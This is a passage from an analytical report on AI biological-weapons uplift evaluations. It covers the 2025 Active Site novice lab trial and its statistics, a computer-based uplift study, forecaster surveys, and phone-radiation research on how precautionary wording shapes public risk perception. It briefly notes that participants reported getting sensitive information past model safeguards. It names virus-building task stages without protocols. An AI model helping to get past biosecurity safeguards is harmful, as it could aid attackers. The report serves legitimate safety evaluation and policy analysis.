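| Uses warnings as advertising | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| Avoids warnings because they cost money | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |

The candid company is three times as likely to issue a warning if the ability is present as if it is absent (90 divided by 30). The reader's starting odds are 1 to 4, and multiplying them by three gives 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. The advertising company warns equally often in both cases, so its warning leaves the estimate at 20 per cent. Even a reader who completely distrusts a warning therefore keeps their earlier estimate and has no new reason to think the model is safe.

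The third row matters because Ho and Berg suspected the opposite motive from the one Sacks and LeCun alleged. They pointed out that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, since a finding of danger brings delays and restrictions. If developers act on that incentive, their warnings deserve more weight than a candid company's would, and their all-clears deserve less. Anyone who discounts the warnings as self-interested has to explain why developers would want attention more than they want to sell an unrestricted product.

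Critics have interests too. LeCun has since founded an AI company committed to open source. Several of Peppin's co-authors worked at Cohere and Mistral, two AI developers that strict rules could burden. The anonymous biologist's post was sponsored by Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies, and it quotes Mechanize's essays at length. If a stake in the outcome were enough to dismiss a claim, readers would have to dismiss most of the scepticism as well. It is better to check the claims, but this is hard for the biological tests because the companies keep so much of the evidence private.

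### What an outside check could settle

An independent assessor with access to the model, the private questions and the marking schemes could settle several of these disputes. It could confirm the scores, find out whether the planning trial's threshold was achievable, and check that Anthropic had set it before seeing the results. It could also run the same tests on rival models, which would show whether Opus 4 was more capable than they were or had only been tested more thoroughly.

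Little of this happens routinely. Ho and Berg found that outside bodies published biological assessments infrequently, often could not test the newest models before release, and sometimes withheld the models' names. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed five models in May 2024 without identifying them. The outside reviewers who agreed with Anthropic about Mythos 5.1 could see only the evidence Anthropic had made public. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, has proposed licensed technical auditors who would enforce biosecurity safeguards under government authority. Much would depend on who paid the auditors, since an auditor that a developer can replace has a reason to be lenient.

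An audit would show whether a company had reported its tests honestly, but not whether the tests predict what a novice could do in a laboratory. Ho and Berg thought establishing that would take physical trials with human participants, and they expected even those to leave doubt. A trial could exaggerate the help a model gives if it supplies equipment an attacker would struggle to obtain, or understate it if it lasts only a few weeks, because a determined attacker might persist for much longer.

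## How the 2026 laboratory trial of novices was read

A physical trial of the kind Ho and Berg wanted began within weeks of their review. Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempt a series of real laboratory tasks. Half of the participants could use leading AI models, and the other half had only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group. This was the largest public trial of its kind, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance, so it is a good case for judging how much reassurance a careful null result can give.

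### What the novices did

The participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the techniques involved. Four in five were undergraduates, and about half came from biological subjects. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

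All participants could search the web, watch videos and read online forums, but they couldn't post questions or message anyone. The AI group could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers. These included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released a month earlier with its precautionary protections, and, from early August, GPT-5.

Three core tasks represented stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants also did a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group they came from. The researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial had finished, but before they knew who had been in which group.

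| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

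Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. For the core tasks together, the P value was 0.759. The researchers tested only whether AI users did better, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

AI came closest to showing a clear benefit in growing cells, where its users succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in success rates for that task was significant (80 per cent with AI, 63 per cent without), but leaving out the other participants weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

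Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. A larger share of AI users than of internet users reached every step except the last step of assembling DNA. Nobody can reach a late step of a task without passing the earlier ones, so a lead at an early step carries over to the later ones. The 22 comparisons therefore contain much less information than 22 separate experiments would.

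The researchers fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of some benefit of about 86 per cent. This is a reasonable best guess, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and most of the successes behind it came from the two easiest tasks.

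### The sizes of uplift the trial excludes

In the trial's main result, 4 of 77 AI users and 5 of 76 internet users completed all three core tasks. These four numbers are enough to check the interval for that result. The calculation below is independent of the paper's and uses the standard textbook approximation, based on the logarithm of the ratio.

1. The completion rates are 4/77 = 0.0519 and 5/76 = 0.0658. Their ratio is 0.79, and its natural logarithm is −0.236.
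2. The standard error of the logarithm is √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = √0.424 = 0.651.
3. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 × 0.651 = 1.276 either side of −0.236, from −1.512 to 1.040.
4. Converting back from logarithms gives a ratio between 0.22 and 2.83.

Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62. Their upper limit happens to match that of the combined model, which estimates something different. Under both calculations, the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half.

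The second step shows why a trial of 153 people was so imprecise. Only nine people finished, and the terms for them, 1/4 and 1/5, account for nearly all of the standard error. If two more AI users had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 and the interval would have run from 0.38 to 3.7. Before the trial, the researchers had expected about 19 per cent of participants to finish without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they estimated that such a trial would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36 per cent of the time, and a tripling 73 per cent.

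The trial therefore excludes a fivefold uplift, and probably a threefold one, but not a twofold one. It also excludes a gain of more than about seven percentage points. A developer with a danger threshold of fivefold uplift could use this result to conclude that the models fall below it, but a developer worried about a doubling could not.

These limits apply only to people with little experience and four hours of training in using AI, who worked for eight weeks with models from mid-2025. Their tasks were separate and somewhat simplified, and others had equipped the laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

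The result makes it less likely that Opus 4 had passed the threshold that Anthropic could not rule out in May 2025. But the trial was not a clean test of Opus 4, because participants moved freely between models and Claude produced only about a quarter of the text. The result also came nine months too late to inform Anthropic's decision.

### The opposite headline in the same month

In February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues also tested novices, this time at a computer, and found a large benefit from AI. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they gave 57 people difficult biology problems from eight collections of test questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did coding tasks, and most completed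 one each.

On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it, while experts using the internet scored 22 per cent. AI-assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four collections that had expert scores. The researchers concluded that AI models "substantially uplift novices". In the laboratory study, Hong and colleagues had concluded that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion" of complex procedures.

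The best-known figure from the computer study is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate". This is an odds ratio, meaning the odds of a right answer for novices with AI divided by the odds for those without it. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a factor of roughly 3.4. That is still a large gain, but novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

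The two results are compatible mainly because the studies tested different things. On a written test, participants can submit a chatbot's answer as their own, and the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did. In a laboratory, participants have to carry out the advice, and a mistake can delay the work by days. Active Site's AI users requested their first materials for assembling DNA sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. The models had often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials.

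The participants also differed. Some people in the computer study had experience testing AI models and writing prompts. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of AI users never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong, and those who used AI more did not do measurably better. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. By the last week, the internet group had become more confident that AI would have helped them, and the AI users less confident that it had.

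The designs also made a benefit easier to detect on the written test than in the laboratory. Each of the ten written-test participants answered many questions, and each question was another chance to see a difference. The laboratory trial's main measure recorded only whether each person had finished after eight weeks.

One computer task gave a result closer to the laboratory trial's. On a long virology problem, people with AI scored 53 per cent and people without it 58 per cent, a difference well within chance. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the advantage people with AI would have had in finding it. If they are right, much of the uplift on other tasks came from finding and understanding published knowledge. The evidence is weak, though, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants.

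Zhang and colleagues sometimes went further than their data. They suggested that AI may be lowering the barrier of "tacit technical knowledge", the hands-on skill that a computer test cannot measure, although they also called AI's effect in physical laboratories an urgent and open question. In the abstract, they wrote that 89.6 per cent of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the body of the paper, they wrote that the same people "provided no indication of difficulty", which is a weaker finding because some may have had difficulty and not mentioned it.

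### What the authors and forecasters made of the trial

Active Site's own summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, is more careful than the announcements of the 2024 studies. It reports the null result and what it calls a positive trend in the same paragraph, and states that the data suggest "with some confidence" that AI did not have a large effect. It also notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the main figure. However, its range for uplift, 0.69 to 2.4 times, is the combined model's estimate for the core tasks, not the wider interval for the registered measure, so people who read only the summary would think the trial was somewhat more precise than it was.

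One of the trial's authors drew lessons for policy in a post for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. The author calls the result very informative because it led several people to revise their estimates of the risk "somewhat downwards", but argues against treating it as a replacement for other safety tests. The trial covered only one kind of threat, a novice doing laboratory work, and may have underestimated how much the models could help someone who had learned to use them well. Four new leading models came out during the trial.

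Like Anthropic in 2025, the author wanted companies to build safeguards before anyone had shown they were needed. The author proposed regular trials, perhaps every six months, alongside the quicker tests that companies run on each new model. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building some leading sets of biology questions. The proposal assumes that a company can still tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it cannot do once it has released a model for anyone to download and modify.

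The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the result before they saw it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Group | Forecast, internet only | Forecast, internet and AI | Ratio of the two forecasts |
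|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

These are median forecasts. The respondents clearly expected too many AI users to finish, and Parry and colleagues concluded that the models had been less useful than expected. But whether the trial shows they overestimated AI's help depends on the measure. A rise from 12% to 27% is outside the range the trial allows when measured as a gain of 15 percentage points, but within it when measured as a ratio of 2.25. The virologists' forecasts of how many people would finish were the furthest off, yet the ratio they imply is the closest to the combined model's estimate of 1.4.

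The respondents also estimated the probability that people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median fell from 0.3 per cent to 0.2 per cent after they learned the result. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. A change of this size was sensible because the trial tested novices, while the forecast also covered laboratory accidents and trained attackers. If a future trial found that 25 per cent of AI users and 5 per cent of internet users finished, the median respondent would put the risk at 0.7 per cent.

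### Whether novices were the right people to test

Some readers who accepted the result thought Active Site had tested the wrong people. One critic argued that experienced biologists will benefit from a better model long before novices do, because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. On this view, by the time a novice can finish the sequence with AI, the model will have been helping more dangerous people for some time. The critic pointed out that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that worked on biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees, and that a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

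Another reader replied with a rough calculation. If one person in a million wanted to kill millions, there would be about 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. On these figures, novices would be the greater danger unless an expert was more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. The critic accepted that novices are far more numerous but held to the point about timing, since an early warning is more useful.

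Both arguments leave out people between novices and experts, such as science graduates with some laboratory practice. They far outnumber experts and need less help than novices, and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is about people with roughly this background. Active Site's participants had this group's education, or were working toward it, but lacked the laboratory practice. A trial of people with basic laboratory skills would match the threshold more closely and would probably produce more completions, and so a narrower interval.

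The critic also worried that people would mistake "not much novice uplift" for "not much risk", and at least one reader did something similar. An online review of uplift research claimed that neither of Active Site's groups had completed all the core tasks, although nine people had, and concluded that any uplift novices get in the laboratory is too small to be dangerous. The trial cannot support that conclusion, because it did not rule out a doubling and nobody has established how much uplift would be dangerous. The review also criticised the trial as too small and called for more research.

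### Press coverage and the evidence since

Few news outlets seem to have used the trial, and no lawmaker or government agency appears to have publicly based a decision on it. The clearest example in the general press is Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), which is more balanced than its headline. It describes the computer study and the laboratory trial one after the other, reports that four AI users finished compared with five in the control group, and concludes from the trial that the models still have some way to go as laboratory assistants. It also quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

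His remark suggests a different explanation of the null result from the one many readers choose, which is that hands-on skill protects the public and no chatbot could supply it. In the internet-only group, 55 per cent kept their cells alive through the whole task, far more than the researchers had expected of people who had never had a teacher. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue on behalf of SecureBio that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals may be relying too much on inexperience as a barrier.

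In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. For example, a 2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method of joining them, and a 2026 model got both right.

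This makes the trial weaker evidence about current models, since one cause of failure may be going away. It does not show that novices would now succeed with the better advice, and no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have reported results.

A repeat of the same size might be inconclusive. After seeing the first result, respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected 7 per cent of AI users to finish in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in a 2030 one. If eight of 77 AI users finished, close to the 2030 forecast, and five of 76 internet users again finished, the ratio would be about 1.6, with an interval of roughly 0.5 to 4.6. Reporters could again write that AI gave novices no significant help, but a developer could no longer use the trial to rule out a fourfold uplift.

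## What cautious wording does to readers

Most of the misreadings described so far involve someone between the company and the public, such as a headline writer who drops a "might". But readers could also misunderstand a cautious statement quoted word for word, and if they often do, careful reporting will not help much. Psychologists have studied how people read cautious statements on other subjects, mainly the radio waves from mobile phones. Health authorities in many countries tell people there is no convincing evidence of harm, that some doubt remains, and that they can use a headset if they want to be careful. Anthropic similarly took precautions with Claude Opus 4 without having established a danger.

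The experiments described here are about phones, the climate and public statistics, not AI models. Their results may not fully apply to verdicts about AI weapons uplift, because the situations are quite different in some respects.

### Whether a precaution sounds like a danger

A precaution might reassure people by showing that somebody is looking after them, or alarm them by suggesting there is something to guard against. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) tested which happens. In October 2003 they gave each of 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck one of eight short texts about "electrosmog", a popular name for the electromagnetic fields around phones and phone masts. Every text mentioned a debate about the risks and reported that an international commission considered the current limits adequate.

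Six of the eight texts added a precaution. One recommended keeping exposure as low as possible, another described local demands to keep masts away from schools and hospitals, and a third reported that Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in some areas. Separately, half of the eight texts included a sentence saying that some scientists saw "substantial uncertainties" about whether current protection was sufficient. Participants then rated how threatened they felt on a scale from 1 to 7.

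People who had read about a precaution felt more threatened than people who had not (p = 0.009), and it made little difference which precaution it was. The sentence about uncertainty had no detectable effect (p = 0.394). Readers seem to have responded to the authorities' actions rather than to scientific uncertainty, although Wiedemann and Schütz suspected that a single sentence might have been too weak. The effect of the precautions was small, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers by a standard calculation from the published statistics.

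If readers treat AI verdicts in the same way, "not yet determined" will make less of an impression on them than "stricter safeguards". Even accurate headlines about Anthropic's decision would then have caused some alarm.

Some of that alarm is reasonable, because an authority that tightens its limits may have a good reason to. Readers would be wrong to conclude that the danger is proven, but the Innsbruck questionnaire had no question on whether they did. Its results are therefore evidence that precautions make people uneasy, which is only part of what critics of the press coverage allege.

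A second experiment, with 84 people, used a softer precaution, letting residents help decide where masts should go. This time the rise in felt threat was not statistically significant, but participants who read about the precaution had less trust that the authorities were protecting public health (p = 0.021). With about 42 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large change in felt threat, of around 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

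Later studies found weaker effects. Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (2013), in *When precaution creates misunderstandings*, ran the same experiment with 3,902 social science and humanities students at universities in nine countries, varying the precaution, how the text framed it, and whether participants rated phones or masts first. Results differed from country to country and gave "only partial support" to the idea that precautions raise perceived risk, and none to the hope that precautions calm people down.

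*A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2019) combined the experiments on precautions. On average, information about precautions raised the perceived risk of mobile phones by 0.16 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26) and of masts by 0.17 (0.10 to 0.24), or roughly 0.3 of a point on a seven-point scale. A randomly chosen reader of a precautionary text would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of a plain text about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the precaution made no difference.

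The first of those three researchers also wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject, *The Public's Reactions to Precaution*, under the German spelling of his name (Böhmert, 2018). He concluded that the increase was too small to have further effects. In one of his studies, of 298 Australian students, those who read about precautions rated the risk higher but showed no signs of greater anxiety afterwards (Boehmert, Wiedemann et al., 2017). The rise in risk ratings occurred mainly among students who were not anxious by temperament, the opposite of what one might expect.

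Some people do act on precautionary advice, though. In a Swiss experiment that Böhmert describes, 54 per cent of those who read a booklet with such advice tended to change how they used their phones in the next two weeks, compared with 35 per cent of those whose booklet left it out. The advice is meant to change behaviour, and a person can start using a headset without being frightened, just as a company can restrict a model without believing it is dangerous.

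Precautions also reassure some people. In 2004 interviews with the British public about a government leaflet on mobile phones, 40 to 50 per cent said that each recommendation made them more concerned, and 20 to 30 per cent said that it made them less concerned. Fewer than a third had recognised the recommendations. These are self-reports, which are weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups, but they suggest that an average effect can hide opposite reactions among readers.

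### The 2026 experiment in Germany and Greece

The largest recent test mostly failed to find the effect. Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, surveyed 2,169 adults, using quotas to make the samples roughly representative by age, gender and region. They had published their predictions in advance. One group read a basic text, which said there was no evidence of harm below the legal limits but some scientific uncertainties remained. A second group also read advice on reducing their exposure. A third group read all of this and an explanation of the difference between prevention, which deals with known risks, and precaution, which deals with unproven ones.

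| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Basic text | Plus precautions | Plus precautions and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about the fields | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger if the user takes no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger if the user takes precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Trust in radiation authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |
| How consistent the text seemed | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.36 |

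Adding the precautions did not significantly change how worried people were or how much they trusted the authorities. This null result needs the same care as those from the uplift trials. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the effect on worry between −0.05 and 0.3 points. That range includes no effect and, just barely, the small effect that earlier studies had found, but the experiment is good evidence against a large one.

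The precautions did raise the rating of how dangerous phones are if the user takes no precautions. This question is the closest to a developer's verdict, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds concern what a model could do without safeguards. A reader who reacted the same way to an AI verdict would consider the unprotected model more dangerous but not the one on sale, which is sensible. But readers can make that distinction only if the report mentions the safeguards, and some of the coverage of ChatGPT agent did not.

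People who read the explanation of precaution were no less worried than those who read only the precautions, and significantly more worried than those who read the basic text. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues had expected the explanation to lower perceived risk, because earlier British research had suggested that people find it contradictory for an authority to call something safe and also recommend care. But readers did not seem to notice a contradiction, since they rated the texts with precautions as more consistent than the basic one. In the thesis, Böhmert had similarly found that explaining the authority's motive made no difference, while explaining why the precautions work made people think phones more dangerous when used without them.

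Anthropic's explanation that its safety levels describe protections is still worth giving, because it can help careful readers avoid a mistake. But the phone research suggests it is unlikely to make anyone less worried.

People's existing attitudes mattered much more than the text they read. Greek participants rated their worry at 4.30 and German participants at 2.55, a gap almost six times the largest difference between the texts. Eggeling-Böcker and Karabetsos (2025) had also reported that precautionary information mostly did not make phones seem riskier. People who considered the topic more important saw more risk in it, but they did not react differently to the precautions. Both papers compare Germans with Greeks and may draw on the same participants, so they should not count as two independent findings.

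The phone experiments differ from AI verdicts in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. The 2026 texts told people what they could do themselves, while the company controls the safeguards on an AI model. The tighter limits and siting rules in the 2005 study are more like those safeguards, and researchers have most often found a rise in perceived risk with official measures of this kind. Most people had used phones for years without noticing any harm, whereas few know what a chatbot can do in biology. The authorities also did not sell phones, whereas an AI company restricts its own product, which some readers may take as a sign that the danger is real and others as advertising.

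### What people made of "possibly carcinogenic"

In May 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the radio waves from mobile phones as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". It uses five groups: strong evidence that something causes cancer in humans (Group 1), probably carcinogenic (2A), possibly carcinogenic (2B), not classifiable (3) and probably not carcinogenic (4). *Mind the uncertainties*, an article about the Swedish public's view of cancer risks, points out that the groups describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk.

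Readers can easily confuse the strength of the evidence for a risk with the size of the risk. In an invented example, researchers are certain that one substance raises the number of cancer cases from 100 to 101 in a million people, and suspect from a few poor studies that another raises it from 100 to 200. A ranking by strength of evidence would put the first substance in the highest group and the second in a lower one, although the second may be far more dangerous. Similarly, a company could be certain that one AI model saves a novice a little time, and unable to rule out that another multiplies the novice's chances of success by five.

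The label therefore resembles a "cannot rule out" verdict in that both describe the state of the evidence. Scientific American's 2011 blog post *Radiation from Cell Phones Flagged as "Possibly"--Not Probably--Carcinogenic* interpreted the decision as meaning that there were enough unknowns "not to rule out" long-term effects on health.

But doubt had opposite effects in the two cases. IARC's experts found the evidence of a link between phones and cancer credible, but they could not completely rule out bias or confounding (distortion by some other factor), which helped keep phones out of a higher group. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, so it moved the model up to a stricter level of protection. IARC was unsure whether a positive finding was real, whereas Anthropic was unsure whether its tests had missed something or measured the wrong thing. The label "possibly carcinogenic"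 is also part of a published scale, so a reader who looks it up can see that two groups are more serious, while "cannot rule out" is not part of any such scale.

*Do people understand IARC's 2B categorization of RF fields from cell phones?* (2014) asked 2,013 students at the University of Innsbruck 13 questions about IARC's own press release. Most misunderstood what the release said about the probability that phones cause cancer, and most misunderstood its description of how much the risk might increase. They greatly overestimated the size of the possible risk.

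This is probably the most troubling result for anyone who thinks accurate wording is enough. The students were answering questions about IARC's own words, not a journalist's summary, and university students are likely to read such a text better than average. But the survey had no comparison group with a clearer text, so it does not show how much of the misunderstanding a better press release would have prevented.

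In *Effects of generalization descriptions on risk perception*, Freudenstein, Boerner and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 629 people to read an excerpt from the original release, the excerpt with an explanation of what the possible cancer risk referred to, or a rewritten version that also stressed this limit. All three groups rated electromagnetic sources as riskier after reading, according to *Generalisation increases risk perception for all sources of electromagnetic fields*, a summary by ARPANSA, the Australian radiation protection agency. People who strongly believed that the risk extended from one source to others also gave higher risk ratings to every source except mobile phones.

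An AI verdict also covers only one model, without safeguards, and one kind of user, but a report can easily stretch it to cover today's AI in general. If the phone results carry over, readers will become more worried about AI as a whole even when the report states the scope clearly. That may be less of an error for AI than for phones. Developers build their models in similar ways and often reach similar abilities within months of each other, so a warning about one model is some evidence about its rivals.

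People who overestimate a risk do not always act on it. In a poll by the market research firm TNS soon after IARC's announcement, 80 per cent of mobile phone users had heard of the report but fewer than 20 per cent planned to do anything about it, according to eWeek's *Mobile Users Brush Off Reports of Cell Phone, Cancer Link* (2011). Phone users could at least do something, whereas a member of the public who reads that a chatbot might help a terrorist can do little except worry, support a law, or ignore the news.

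### Words that stand in for numbers

A verbal probability is a word or phrase, such as "possible" or "unlikely", used in place of a number. Organisations that rely on such words have tried to define them. In the scales that *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares, "likely" means 66 to 90 per cent for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66 to 100 per cent for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and 60 to 90 per cent for NATO.

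Readers do not keep to these definitions. Budescu and colleagues asked people what probabilities the IPCC's phrases meant to them, and EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises the results. The answers matched the IPCC's definitions poorly, varied widely and overlapped from one phrase to the next. Some people put the phrases in the wrong order. Showing them the IPCC's conversion table helped only slightly. People also tended to read phrases for low probabilities as higher than the panel meant, and phrases for high probabilities as lower.

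People differ in how they interpret words like "likely", but each person is fairly consistent, according to several reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. One person might regularly take "likely" to mean at least a 50 per cent chance, and another at least 75. Other researchers have questioned that consistency, because context changes what a phrase means. *Verbal probabilities*, an article on the same problem, notes that when information is ambiguous, people's interpretations are especially sensitive to context, including how severe or memorable a hazard's consequences are.

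"Cannot rule out" is not on any of the three scales, and it would be hard to add because it can describe a remote danger as well as a likely one. Readers therefore have to infer a probability from the context. In these stories the context is terrorism and pandemics, which are among the most severe and memorable threats.

Because readers' guesses tend towards the middle, whether they are likely to be too worried or too relaxed depends on a probability that the companies have not published. Readers who guessed a 30 per cent chance that Opus 4 had passed the threshold would have been far too worried if Anthropic privately put the chance at 3 per cent, and too relaxed if it put the chance at 70 per cent. Critics who say the public overreacts to these verdicts and campaigners who say it underreacts are both assuming a probability they don't know.

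This research applies to verdicts only by analogy, because the IPCC's terms describe how likely an event is, while a verdict is about whether a model already has an ability. But the finding that people interpret the same wording very differently should easily carry over, since readers disagreed even about the IPCC's phrases, which come with a published key.

The choice of phrase also draws readers' attention towards an event or away from it, whatever its probability. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain can fairly say either that there is some chance of rain or that rain is doubtful, but people who hear the first are probably more likely to take an umbrella. The invented trial B can likewise be described truthfully in two ways. "No significant uplift" draws attention to the possibility that the model does not help, and "cannot rule out a fivefold uplift" to the possibility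 that it helps a great deal. A company, journalist or lobbyist can therefore choose which impression to give without saying anything untrue.

The word "can" causes a different problem. An advertisement saying that a battery can last two days may be true if it did so once in ideal conditions, but a buyer may expect it to last that long routinely. Developers test for capability, meaning what a model can do at its best, so their definitions rely on "can" or "could". The novices in Active Site's laboratory trial saw something closer to typical performance. A reader told that a model "can" help somebody make a known weapon may imagine reliable help, but the testers meant that it sometimes gives good enough answers when skilled people question it.

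The verdict that a company "cannot rule out" that a model "can" help a novice contains two qualifications. "Cannot rule out" means the company is unsure, and "can" describes an ability that people might never use. Readers who drop the first qualification conclude that the model can help a novice, and those who drop both conclude that it helps terrorists. Each shorter version sounds like a summary of the one before, which may be why careful people make this mistake.

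Companies could avoid much of this by publishing a probability range, such as "between 5 and 30 per cent, in our judgment". Readers would then know that the company considers the ability less likely than not, which they could not learn from any of the 2025 verdicts. The wording would also make clear that the estimate rests on the judgment of a few specialists. An exact figure can give what *Verbal probabilities* quotes as an "illusion of rigor", because readers might take "10 per cent" for a measurement.

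### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

A company might hesitate to give a range if it expected that admitting doubt would make people distrust it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this with texts written like news articles, in four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website. The texts covered disputed subjects, including climate change and immigration, and expressed uncertainty in words or as a numerical range. People's beliefs about a subject affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

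That is mildly encouraging for AI, where readers already disagree strongly, because it suggests that stating a doubt need not drive worried and sceptical readers further apart. But readers who disagree about AI verdicts often disagree about the speaker's motives, and a reader who thinks a company is promoting itself may see its doubts as part of the promotion.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics, showing some a single figure and others a numerical range. The range lowered trust in the figure slightly, if at all, and did not change trust in the source. Lower trust in the figure is arguably the correct response, since the range was meant to show that the figure was uncertain.

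Uncertainty is easier to express for a COVID-19 statistic than for a judgment about an AI model. The number of infections has a true value that better data would help estimate more precisely, and a statistical method produces the range. But people might still disagree about whether a model meets a threshold as loosely worded as "meaningfully help", even with perfect data. The study still gives reason to doubt that a company would lose much trust by giving its estimate as a range.

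The effect of admitting doubt may depend on what the doubt is about. Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein (2021), in *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization*, observed that guidebooks often recommend disclosing uncertainty although evidence on its effects is sparse and inconclusive. They tested the effects of expressing doubt about whether a hazard exists, how large the risk is and how well people are protected. A numerical statement of uncertainty about the size of the risk had no effect on anything they measured. Describing doubt about whether the protection was adequate increased fears, and explaining that doubt made the text harder to understand. It did not reduce trust in the exposure limits.

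In 2005, a sentence expressing much the same doubt about protection had not affected how threatened people felt. The later result may come from a stronger description, or one of the two results may be due to chance. If the later one is right, people might be less frightened when a company says it is unsure what its model can do than when it says it is unsure whether its safeguards will hold. Companies would then have a reason to talk about their doubts about abilities and keep quiet about their doubts about safeguards. Outsiders need to know about the safeguards at least as much, because a model with dangerous abilities is much less of a worry if its safeguards are reliable than if anyone can get round them.

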